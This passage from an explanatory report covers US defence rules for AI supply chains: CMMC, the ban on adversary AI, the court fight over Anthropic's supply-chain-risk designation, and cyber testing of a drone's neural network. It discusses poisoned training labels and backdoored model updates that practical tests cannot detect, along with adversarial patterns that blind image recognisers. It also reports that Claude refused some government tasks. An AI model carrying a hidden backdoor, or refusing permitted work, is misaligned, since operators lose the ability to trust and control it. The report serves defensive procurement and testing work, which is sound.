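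CMMC has three levels. A company at level 1 checks itself every year against 15 basic requirements, such as limiting who can log in. Level 2 has 110 requirements from NIST SP 800-171, and many companies at this level need an outside assessor every three years. Level 3 adds 24 more for the most sensitive programmes, and government assessors carry out the checks. The Department is phasing the scheme into contracts over three years. A company cannot win a contract if it lacks the level that the contract specifies.

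Companies that accept cybersecurity clauses without investing enough to comply with them risk legal action by the Justice Department. Freshfields' *AI supply chain and security* reports a steady series of settlements between the department and such companies in 2025.

Congress told the Department to build the section 1513 framework as an extension of schemes such as CMMC, which makes sense administratively because the assessors and paperwork already exist. But NIST wrote SP 800-171 to protect the *confidentiality* of information, and integrity is at least as important for the model. An assessor at the drone's maker would ask who can open the folder of training pictures and whether the computers have up-to-date protection against malicious software. Those measures make intrusion harder, but no requirement covers checking whether a picture labelled "lorry" shows a lorry. A company could therefore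 meet every requirement and still deliver a network that fails to detect rocket launchers.

The certificate also covers the company's computers, not the product. Once the weights are on the drone, the programme office has to rely on the weapon's authorisation process.

For the drone's maker and the company that labels its pictures, the various rules would mean roughly this:

| Rule | The drone's maker | The labelling company |
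|---|---|---|
| CMMC | Certify the computers that hold the army's non-public pictures and drawings | Certify its own computers if the maker sends it such pictures |
| Section 1513, once it is in contracts | Protect code, weights and data against theft, tampering and poisoning | Protect the data, if the maker's contract passes the duty down |
| Ban on AI from adversary nations | Establish where the pre-trained model came from | Check the origin of any AI tool that suggests labels |
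| Exclusion of a named supplier | Find the supplier's products in its work for the Department, report them and stop using them when told to | The same, if its subcontract contains the clause |

If the maker sends out only photographs bought from a public website, the labelling company may not need a certificate. Yet a wrong label on a public photograph harms the network as much as a wrong label on a secret one. Separate security clearance rules apply to secret photographs.

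### AI from adversary nations

According to AI Law Wiki's *NDAA FY2026 AI Provisions*, section 1532 of the same act prohibits Chinese and Russian AI systems, names the Chinese developer DeepSeek, and is the first federal statute to ban specific foreign AI products. A wiki is a weak authority for a legal duty, so contractors should read the section itself, especially to see how far it restricts their own tools.

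A ban by origin is harder to apply to pre-trained models than to finished products with a maker's name on them, because anyone can download an open model, train it a little further and publish the result under a new name. If the drone's contractor took a model that an American had posted on an American website, the contractor might not know that it was built from a Chinese one. A bill of materials that traces the model back to its first training would show its origin, if such a record exists.

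The ban is also a rough substitute for inspection. An intruder can poison an American model as easily as a foreign one, and most Chinese models probably contain no backdoor aimed at American drones. But no test can reliably show that finished weights are clean, so excluding developers whom a hostile government could pressure removes a danger that an office would struggle to detect.

### The power to exclude a supplier

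In 2010, Congress worried that a global computer industry had left defence systems open to attack, so it gave the Secretary the power to exclude individual companies from supplying national security systems. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) explains that this power, in section 3252 of title 10 of the United States Code, applies to a company that presents a "supply chain risk". Congress defined this as the risk that "an adversary" may "sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, or otherwise subvert" a national security system. A chip maker controlled by a foreign intelligence service would clearly present this risk if it supplied the drone.

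To exclude a company, the Secretary must consult procurement officials, find in writing that exclusion is necessary and that no less intrusive measure is reasonably available, and tell Congress which measures the Department considered. The Department's regulations also call for a risk assessment by its under secretary for intelligence. The company does not get the hearing that contractors normally receive before a ban.

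A second statute, section 4713 of title 41, comes from the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. Its definition of supply chain risk covers acts by "any person" rather than only an adversary, and it uses "extract data, or otherwise manipulate" where the older law uses "subvert". These differences largely determined the outcome of the Anthropic dispute.

### The designation of Anthropic

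Anthropic makes the language model Claude, which American defence and intelligence agencies had used since 2024. Its terms for the Department prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In autumn 2025 the Department asked for a contract that allowed "all lawful uses", and in January 2026 Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered that every contract for AI services include similar wording. Anthropic gave up most of its other restrictions but kept these two. It argued that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare and that Congress had not written existing surveillance law with AI in mind.

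On 24 February Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree. He threatened to designate the company a supply chain risk, or to declare it essential to national security and compel it to supply Claude without restrictions. On 27 February President Trump told all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do any business with the company. The formal designation followed on 3 March, under both statutes.

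The Department argued mainly that elected leaders and their officials decide how to fight, and that no supplier may veto their decisions. In a four-page memorandum, Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, wrote that AI models are "acutely vulnerable to manipulation" and that Anthropic could disable or alter Claude during an operation. He also objected that the company wanted a role in approving operational decisions. He later traced this objection to a meeting where the company had suggested that the Department call for permission to make an exception. The memorandum also cited the company's conduct in the press.

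The evidence that Anthropic could remotely control its models on the Department's systems was weak. Anthropic presented unrebutted evidence that it could not see, change or switch off a model there, and that the Department and its contractors tested each new version before using it. In court, the Department then shifted to arguing that Anthropic might deliver a poisoned version in a future update.

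### Two courts and two statutes

On 27 August 2026 Judge Rita Lin, of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, set aside the designation under section 3252. She read the definition as aimed at covert acts, not open disagreement over contract terms, and found no reason to expect sabotage from a company that had been stating its limits for months. The Department had not discussed any less intrusive measure, and the risk assessment came from Michael, who was negotiating the contract, rather than the under secretary for intelligence. She also held that the government had punished Anthropic for its speech and denied it a chance to respond. The Department conceded that no statute supported Hegseth's order that contractors cut all ties with the company.

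Four weeks later, the federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold the exclusion under section 4713. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that Anthropic trains Claude not to do certain tasks, and that the Department "reasonably feared" Anthropic might also restrict tasks the Department considers necessary. According to the Associated Press' *Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic a Supply Chain Risk* (2026), the majority had no reason to doubt the company's "noble intentions" but held that the definition depends "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it".

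The majority also accepted Hegseth's preference for a clean break over a slow review of each system that used Claude. It found that the exclusion resulted from the failed negotiations and not from Anthropic's public statements, as National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* explains. The two courts disagree about the reason for the exclusion but not about the meaning of the statutes, because the majority accepted that the older law requires a hostile motive and said that the newer one does not.

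Judge Karen Henderson dissented. She argued that "otherwise manipulate" should share the sense of deception in "sabotage" and "maliciously introduce," which precede it in the same list. On her reading, the phrase does not cover a company that openly enforces a lawful restriction.

### Whether a dispute over terms is a supply chain risk

After these rulings, whether the Secretary can exclude a supplier over a dispute about terms of use depends on which statute the Secretary uses. Section 3252 appears to cover sabotage but not such a dispute. Section 4713 can cover one, at least where the supplier builds its limits on use into the product.

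Suppose the drone's contractor trains the network never to propose a vehicle marked with a red cross, and adds a contract term that forbids using the network in a weapon without a human operator. The majority could call the training manipulation because it changes what the drone does, though that description would fit poorly if the army had asked for the change. The contract term doesn't alter the network's weights, so the army would still be physically able to break it. It is unclear whether a written restriction alone is enough, but the majority's worry about future versions suggests that the Department could treat the term as a sign of what the contractor might build into them.

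The argument for the broad reading is practical, since a commander whose drone will not propose a target has the same problem whether an enemy or a conscientious engineer caused it. The America First Policy Institute, which filed a brief for the government, argues in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* that a supplier's power to withhold or alter critical technology creates operational risk even without intent to sabotage. The majority also cited occasions when Claude had refused government tasks. In one case, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention had been using the ordinary commercial model, and Anthropic resolved the problem.

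However, a restriction in a contract is visible before anyone signs, so the Department can respond by buying from another supplier. Congress created a faster and harsher power because saboteurs hide what they do, and an office cannot negotiate over a backdoor it doesn't know about. The broad reading also has few natural limits. National Law Review points out that it could reach any software company that pushes updates or cuts off customers who don't pay. It would easily cover the drone's contractor, which retrains the network every few weeks.

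The Department's fear of a poisoned update has a sound technical basis, since a skilled developer can hide a backdoor from every practical test. But that risk applies to every developer, and in California the Department accepted that Anthropic's technology was no riskier than any other "black box" model. The remaining question was whether the Department trusted the company. Trust is a legitimate reason to choose one supplier over another, but a court can check very little when a supplier is excluded for lack of it. The procedural steps matter for this reason. A serious account of less intrusive measures would show whether the Department had considered, for example, holding the weights itself and refusing updates it had not tested.

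### What contractors have to do meanwhile

The exclusion under section 4713 stands for now. Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case, and the administration opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, 2026). Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) says such petitions are unlikely to succeed but that this one has better prospects than most, given the dissent and the conflict with the California ruling. The firm openly criticizes the decision.

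The ban applies to a contractor through clauses in its contracts, chiefly FAR 52.204-30, which forbids using excluded products "as part of the performance of the contract". If the drone maker's engineers used Claude to write the program that trains the network, they would almost certainly have to report it and might have to stop. It is less clear whether the clause covers an accounting tool built on Claude, because the whole company uses the tool, not just the drone project. Defence contractors have also received requests, in varying forms, to certify that they do not use Anthropic's products. A careful company would check what its labelling subcontractor uses before signing such a certification.

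## How weapons are tested against cyber attack, and what the tests found

A contract can require the drone's maker to encrypt the weights and control who logs in, and an assessor can confirm that the maker did both. But testers have to attack the drone's computer to find out whether the drone would still reach its target during an attack. American testers have done this to weapons for well over a decade, and much of what they have reported is discouraging.

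### Compliance and survivability

Compliance means that the controls on a system's list are in place, while survivability means that the system completes its mission despite a cyber attack. A drone can be compliant without being survivable. For example, its console may require a password, as the list specifies, while its onboard computer accepts commands from any laptop that a depot worker plugs into the maintenance port.

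CSIAC notes that the older weapons that testers examined all had an authorisation to operate, and that the Department had more than 40 instructions on cyber matters, but that nobody had set a minimum level of performance under cyber attack. For almost all of these weapons, the only binding cyber requirement was enough compliance to get the authorisation. NDIA (2021), a defence industry association, published slides that give "It depends" as the answer to whether a system with 90 per cent compliance is more survivable than one with 70 per cent. A drone with 90 per cent compliance may be easier to bring down than one with 70 per cent if the missing 10 per cent includes the check on incoming radio messages.

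The Joint Staff, which advises the Pentagon's leaders on what weapons must be able to do, responded with the Cyber Survivability Endorsement. Laderman, Bodeau and colleagues quote its aim in *Cyber Resiliency Framework and Cyber Survivability Attributes* as "the ability to prevent, mitigate, recover from, and adapt to adverse cyber events". The Joint Staff divides this ability into ten attributes. Six concern prevention: controlling access, making the system harder to detect, protecting data in transit, protecting stored data, protecting critical functions, and shrinking and hardening the attack surface (all the points where an attacker could get in). Two concern mitigation: monitoring for anomalies and helping cyber defenders. The ninth is recovery, and the tenth is keeping the risk acceptable as threats change.

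Several of these resemble security controls. The difference is that whoever orders the weapon should set measurable thresholds for them. For the drone, a recovery threshold might be that it resumes steering within half a second of a malformed radio message in 95 of 100 attempts. A tester can check whether the contractor's drone meets that threshold. *DoD's Cyber Survivability Endorsement* (Pitcher, 2023), a Joint Staff briefing, includes AI and machine learning among the subjects for such thresholds.

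The Joint Staff has reviewed over 340 requirements documents for cyber survivability since January 2017, according to its *Cyber Survivability Endorsement (CSE) Implementation Guide*. That count is weak evidence of how the finished weapons performed. In August 2025 the Pentagon ordered an end to the joint requirements process that included the endorsement, so the drone's office would have to find out who, if anyone, still reviews its thresholds.

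### From a table-top exercise to a red team

Testing follows the Department of Defense's *DoD Instruction 5000.89 Test and Evaluation* (2020), which requires every acquisition programme to go through a repeated cycle of cyber tests, however it buys its system. The details are in a guidebook that divides the work into six phases, which CSIAC (2023) also sets out on a single slide. For the drone, they might look like this:

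| Phase | What testers do | On the drone |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Understand the requirements | Work out what the system must withstand | Agree how long a restart may take in flight |
| 2. Characterise the attack surface | List the ways in | Radio, camera, maintenance port, update files |
| 3. Cooperative vulnerability identification | Look for flaws with the engineers' help | Scan the guidance computer and read the design |
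| 4. Adversarial developmental test | Attack a version still in development | Send malformed messages to a drone on a bench |
| 5. Cooperative vulnerability and penetration assessment | Examine a realistic system openly, with its users | Include the unit's own consoles and laptops |
| 6. Adversarial assessment | Attack while a unit carries out its mission | Try to stop a crew hitting a target on a range |

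Before testers start attacking the system, the programme manager must carry out a mission-based risk assessment, for instance a table-top exercise. In an exercise for a drone, engineers, operators and testers use a diagram of the system to discuss what an attacker could reach and how that would affect the mission. This is inexpensive, and it keeps testers from using their limited time on the battery monitor when the maintenance port matters more.

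In the fifth phase, testers work openly and don't have to avoid detection. The Pentagon's operational test office, DOT&E, described this phase in *Procedures for Operational Test and Evaluation of Cybersecurity in Acquisition Programs* (2014) as a search for all significant vulnerabilities through document reviews, physical inspection, interviews, automated scans and password tests. It can also replace a real attacker's reconnaissance for a red team that has two weeks on a range and can't spend eighteen months studying the drone, as a foreign intelligence service might.

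In the sixth phase, the red team attacks while soldiers fly the drone and defenders watch the network. According to ExecutiveGov, the red team's job includes demonstrating how an attack affects operations. The testers record whether the red team got in, whether anyone noticed, and what happened to the mission. If the red team takes over the console but the crew switches to a spare and hits the target, the drone has survived the attack despite having a serious flaw.

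The Department of Defense says programmes "should" eliminate every mission-critical vulnerability "before fielding the system". The authorisation process is less strict, since an official may accept a known flaw and attach conditions. An office in a hurry will prefer the authorisation process, and can rely on it because "should" does not make the stricter rule mandatory.

Two later manuals tie the tests more closely to the authorisation. The Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.99 Realistic Full Spectrum Survivability and Lethality Testing* (2024) cancelled a 2018 memorandum on which the instruction bases its last two phases, and made the procedure part of a wider test of survivability against cyber attack, physical attack, jamming and other threats, including combinations of them. Testers assess whether the weapon can prevent an attack, mitigate its effects and recover, and their cyber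 results must go into the security documents that the authorising official reads.

The second manual, the Department of War's *DoW Manual 5000.103 Cyber Developmental Test and Evaluation* (2026), closes a larger gap. In effect since 25 February 2026, it requires cyber developmental testing before every authorisation decision in a system's life. Independent testers find a flaw, the engineers fix it, and the testers try again. An official who receives the drone's package can therefore expect evidence that someone attacked a version of the drone, as well as a list of controls.

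### The findings of 2018 and 2021

The best-known public evidence dates from October 2018, when the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the executive branch for Congress, published a review of cyber test reports on selected weapons from 2012 to 2017. The Department of Defense was planning to spend about $1.66 trillion on its major weapons, according to HSToday's *Defense Dept. Just Beginning to Grapple with Scale of Weapon-Systems Cybersecurity Vulnerabilities*. ITPro's *US military weapons systems found to have vulnerabilities* reports that GAO concluded the Department had not prioritized cybersecurity when it built the weapons.

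Testers routinely found vulnerabilities that could keep a weapon from carrying out its mission, and they often needed only simple tools. One two-person team got into a weapon system in an hour and had full control within a day. Another team guessed an administrator's password in nine seconds. One programme had fixed only one of the 20 vulnerabilities found in an earlier assessment. In another case, scanning a system caused parts of it to shut down, the kind of accident the control systems guide warns about. Programme officials nevertheless told GAO they believed their systems were secure, and they dismissed some of the test results as unrealistic.

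GAO chose which reports to read and could not name the weapons because the details were classified. Readers therefore cannot tell from its review what share of American weapons had such flaws, or whether a particular missile did. The review does show that serious flaws were common in the tests GAO examined, and that basic mistakes caused many of them. The problem was probably worse than those tests showed, since GAO noted that some programmes had never been tested and that testers did not imitate the full range of threats.

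In March 2021 GAO examined one possible cause, reviewing five weapon programmes and finding that three of their contracts contained no cybersecurity requirements when the Department awarded them. Only the Air Force had service-wide guidance on writing such requirements. Five programmes are too few to estimate how common such omissions are, but their effect matters more here. A contractor builds and prices what the contract requires, and the Department pays extra for changes it requests later.

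### What the test office reports now

The newer figures come from the office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E), which oversees realistic testing of major weapons and reports to the Secretary and Congress. In its *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026), DOT&E judged six of 12 systems survivable, two partially survivable and four not survivable. Over the previous nine years, it had found 40 of 132 systems (30 per cent) survivable.

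The rise from 30 to 50 per cent in the share of systems rated survivable may be due to chance. If the true rate had stayed at 30 per cent, at least six of 12 systems would still pass about one time in eight. The systems also change from year to year, and they are not a random sample, because the office picks programmes for their cost, importance and political interest. "Survivable" covers more than cyber attack. DOT&E attributes the 2025 shortfalls mainly to cyber weaknesses, but its summary gives no separate pass rate for cyber tests.

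Some tests had gaps. DOT&E judged the testing adequate in 16 of the 26 evaluations it graded, partially adequate in six and inadequate in four. One limitation it lists is that some networks or subsystems were off-limits to cyber testers. There can be good reasons for this, such as a live network that other units depend on, but an enemy could still attack those systems. If the drone's maintenance laptop were off-limits, the red team could miss the easiest way in and the drone could still pass.

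### Fewer people to check the tests

In May 2025 the Secretary ordered DOT&E to cut its civilian staff and drop any functions the law did not require. The divisional figures in a table in GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) add up to 89 authorised civilian posts in May 2025, 30 in June 2025 and 45 in January 2026. Senator Warren's office (2026) cites GAO for a larger fall, from 126 to 30. Both sources give 30 as the low point, but their starting counts differ, perhaps because the table leaves out some parts of the old office.

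The office's Cyber Assessment Program fell from ten posts to five, then recovered to nine by January 2026. Other divisions recovered less. The land warfare division, which would probably be responsible for an army drone, fell from 19 posts to four, then rose to five.

DOT&E's oversight list also shrank, from 265 programmes in fiscal year 2024 to 173 in 2025. This was partly because the office merged entries and removed finished programmes, so the figures don't show that 92 weapons lost oversight. Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026) reports that some of the remaining staff now cover more programmes or unfamiliar kinds of warfare, and that troops could receive weapons with "undocumented shortfalls".

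GAO (2026) also found that a stopped support contract disrupted the office's access to test data for about two months. It did not show that the cuts had let a flawed weapon reach troops, but a year was hardly long enough to show that. One small effect is already on record: in August 2025, DOT&E was too short of staff to observe a cyber assessment of the Department's office software.

A cheap drone might still escape this scrutiny. The Department buys a growing number of weapons through the middle tier of acquisition, a faster route with fewer steps. As of February 2026, DOT&E's list included only 15 of roughly 110 such programmes, according to Military Times' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026). DOT&E staff told GAO they were concerned that the services could use this route to avoid some tests. The Department's instruction still requires cyber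 tests for a drone that is not on the list, but the service buying it would approve the test plan.

Outsiders may also find it harder to follow the test results. In 2026 the Department removed the links to DOT&E's public annual reports and oversight lists, citing operational security. POGO, a group that monitors government, found that the files were still on the website on 17 August and published copies.

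### Testing a network that learned its job

The drone's neural network poses a difficulty for a red team that the radio doesn't, because it has too many possible inputs to test them all. A colour picture of 640 by 480 pixels contains 921,600 numbers, each with 256 possible values, so the number of possible pictures has more than two million digits. Nearly all of them are meaningless static, but the pictures a camera could really take are still far too many to try.

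Testers therefore take samples. If the network finds the tank in all of 300 independent trials, its true miss rate could still be as high as about 1 per cent, by the same calculation as for the printed decal that failed 21 times. Lowering that limit to one in 1,000 would take about 3,000 trials without a miss. Both limits hold only if the trials resemble what the drone will meet in use. Unlike snow or dust, an enemy tries to learn from the test report. An enemy who finds one pattern that hides a tank can paint it on every tank, and the miss rate in that battle could be far above 1 per cent even if the testers' calculations were correct.

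Testers have to search for the inputs that the neural network handles worst, as researchers have done in academic experiments with painted and printed patterns. They could search much more widely in simulation. DOT&E wants the Department to invest in a credible synthetic range for autonomous systems, where real hardware and software would run in simulated conditions. But camouflage has worked less well in photographs of physical models than in simulation, so testers would still have to repeat a sample of the attacks outdoors.

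Retraining can make some of the results obsolete. A red team's findings about the radio and the maintenance port still apply to a drone with new weights, but its findings about which patterns hide a tank may not. If a red team needs three months' notice and the contractor retrains the network every month, the version that prompted the request will have been replaced by the time the team arrives. The office could test each new version with its fixed set of deceptive pictures and save the red team for larger changes, but passing that test would show only that the new version resists the old attacks.

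Few people have all the skills for this work. DOT&E says that measuring the risk of AI-enabled systems takes expertise in software integration and data analytics. It also wants cyber testers to know more about AI-based attack and defence in cyberspace, which mainly means using AI to break into computers or protect them. Fooling an image recogniser is a different skill, and a team that is excellent at hacking radios may lack it. The drone's office may need to add a machine learning researcher to the red team, and to plan for that early, because the Department already has too few trained red teams.

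In December 2024, the Department issued Manual 5000.101, on operational and live fire testing of AI-enabled and autonomous systems. In Manual 5000.99, issued the same day, it made its Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Officer responsible for issuing test methods for AI. Its research and engineering office published a guidebook in February 2025 on testing AI-enabled systems during development.

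No published report appears to describe how the learned component of a named American weapon performed under cyber attack. DOT&E lists a report to the Senate Armed Services Committee on "Testing for Artificial Intelligence System Survivability" as complete, but it does not appear to be public. DARPA's exercises against battlefield AI have not produced published findings either. Testers may be keeping useful results secret, since a list of patterns that blind a drone would be very useful to an enemy. For now, the best public evidence comes from the laboratory experiments, which researchers ran on commercial or academic networks.

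### Does the paperwork get in the way?

Some of the sharpest criticism of the authorisation process comes from people who test weapons for the Department. In slides published by NDIA (2021), Sarah Standard, a defence test official, wrote that getting an authorisation to operate had become the focus of developmental test contracts "and remains so today". The contracts paid for vulnerability scans and standard settings because these were required for the authorisation package. Money and skilled people are limited, so documenting controls leaves less time for test attacks on a weapon such as a drone.

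This criticism is largely right about the older weapons, which were authorised but still failed their tests. Documents do harm when producing them becomes the goal of the work, but that is not a reason for the Department to drop its records. If a red team breaks into one drone in a fleet of 600, the army needs records to find out which of the others have the same software.

The Department's response includes requiring tests before every authorisation decision and allowing continuous authorisation, which it set out in a February 2022 memorandum. Under continuous authorisation, an official lets a system keep running and changing as long as its owners monitor its controls, actively defend it and build its software by an approved secure method. This replaces the review of an authorisation package every few years.

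GAO has also pressed for more frequent testing. In a review of the Department's test policies, it made 13 recommendations, including repeated rounds of testing and the use of digital twins, which are detailed computer models of a weapon. The Department accepted seven, partly accepted five and rejected one. In March 2026, GAO still listed its recommendation to bring testers into acquisition strategies as open. GovWin's *Cybersecurity Provisions in the Draft FY 2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2025) lists Senate proposals to assess real-time threat monitoring for weapons and to forbid eliminating cyber assessment capabilities used in testing. These proposals were in the Senate's version of the bill, before the two chambers agreed on a final text.

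### A weapon that spends two years in a crate

Continuous authorisation suits a recognition service on a headquarters server that produces logs every second and that engineers can repair the same day. A drone spends most of its life in a crate without power, where it sends no data and cannot be attacked by radio, so nobody can monitor it continuously.

A drone's risk can still change while it sits in a depot. Researchers may discover a flaw in one of its software libraries, or an enemy may recover a drone from the same batch and learn how to fool its neural network. Someone at the depot might tamper with the stored drones or the laptop that updates them. The Department of Defense requires test plans to describe how a system's survivability will be re-evaluated in service as the system and the threats change.

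For a stored munition, the office can do much of this without opening the crates. It can automatically check the drone's bill of materials against each day's list of new software flaws, and monitor the update laptop like any other computer. It can also set aside a few drones for testers to try each new attack on. Because all 600 drones carry the same model weights, a pattern that fools one will probably fool the rest.

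If someone tampers with individual drones, finding one intact does not show that the others are. If 30 of the 600 drones had been altered, a random inspection of 60 would have about a 96 per cent chance of including at least one of them. If only one had been altered, the chance would be 10 per cent. The signature check that each drone runs when the crew switches it on therefore has to catch, before launch, any tampering that the sampling misses.

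After launch, the weapon may provide twenty minutes of data if the radio link lasts. A missile that spends ten years in a ship's launcher may provide more because the ship can run its self-tests, but these can confirm only that the missile is in the state its makers intended. For either weapon, an ordinary authorisation with a fixed date for new test attacks on sample rounds would reflect the available data more accurately than a continuous one. The office would have to buy the sample rounds at the start because the production line may have closed by the time it needs them.
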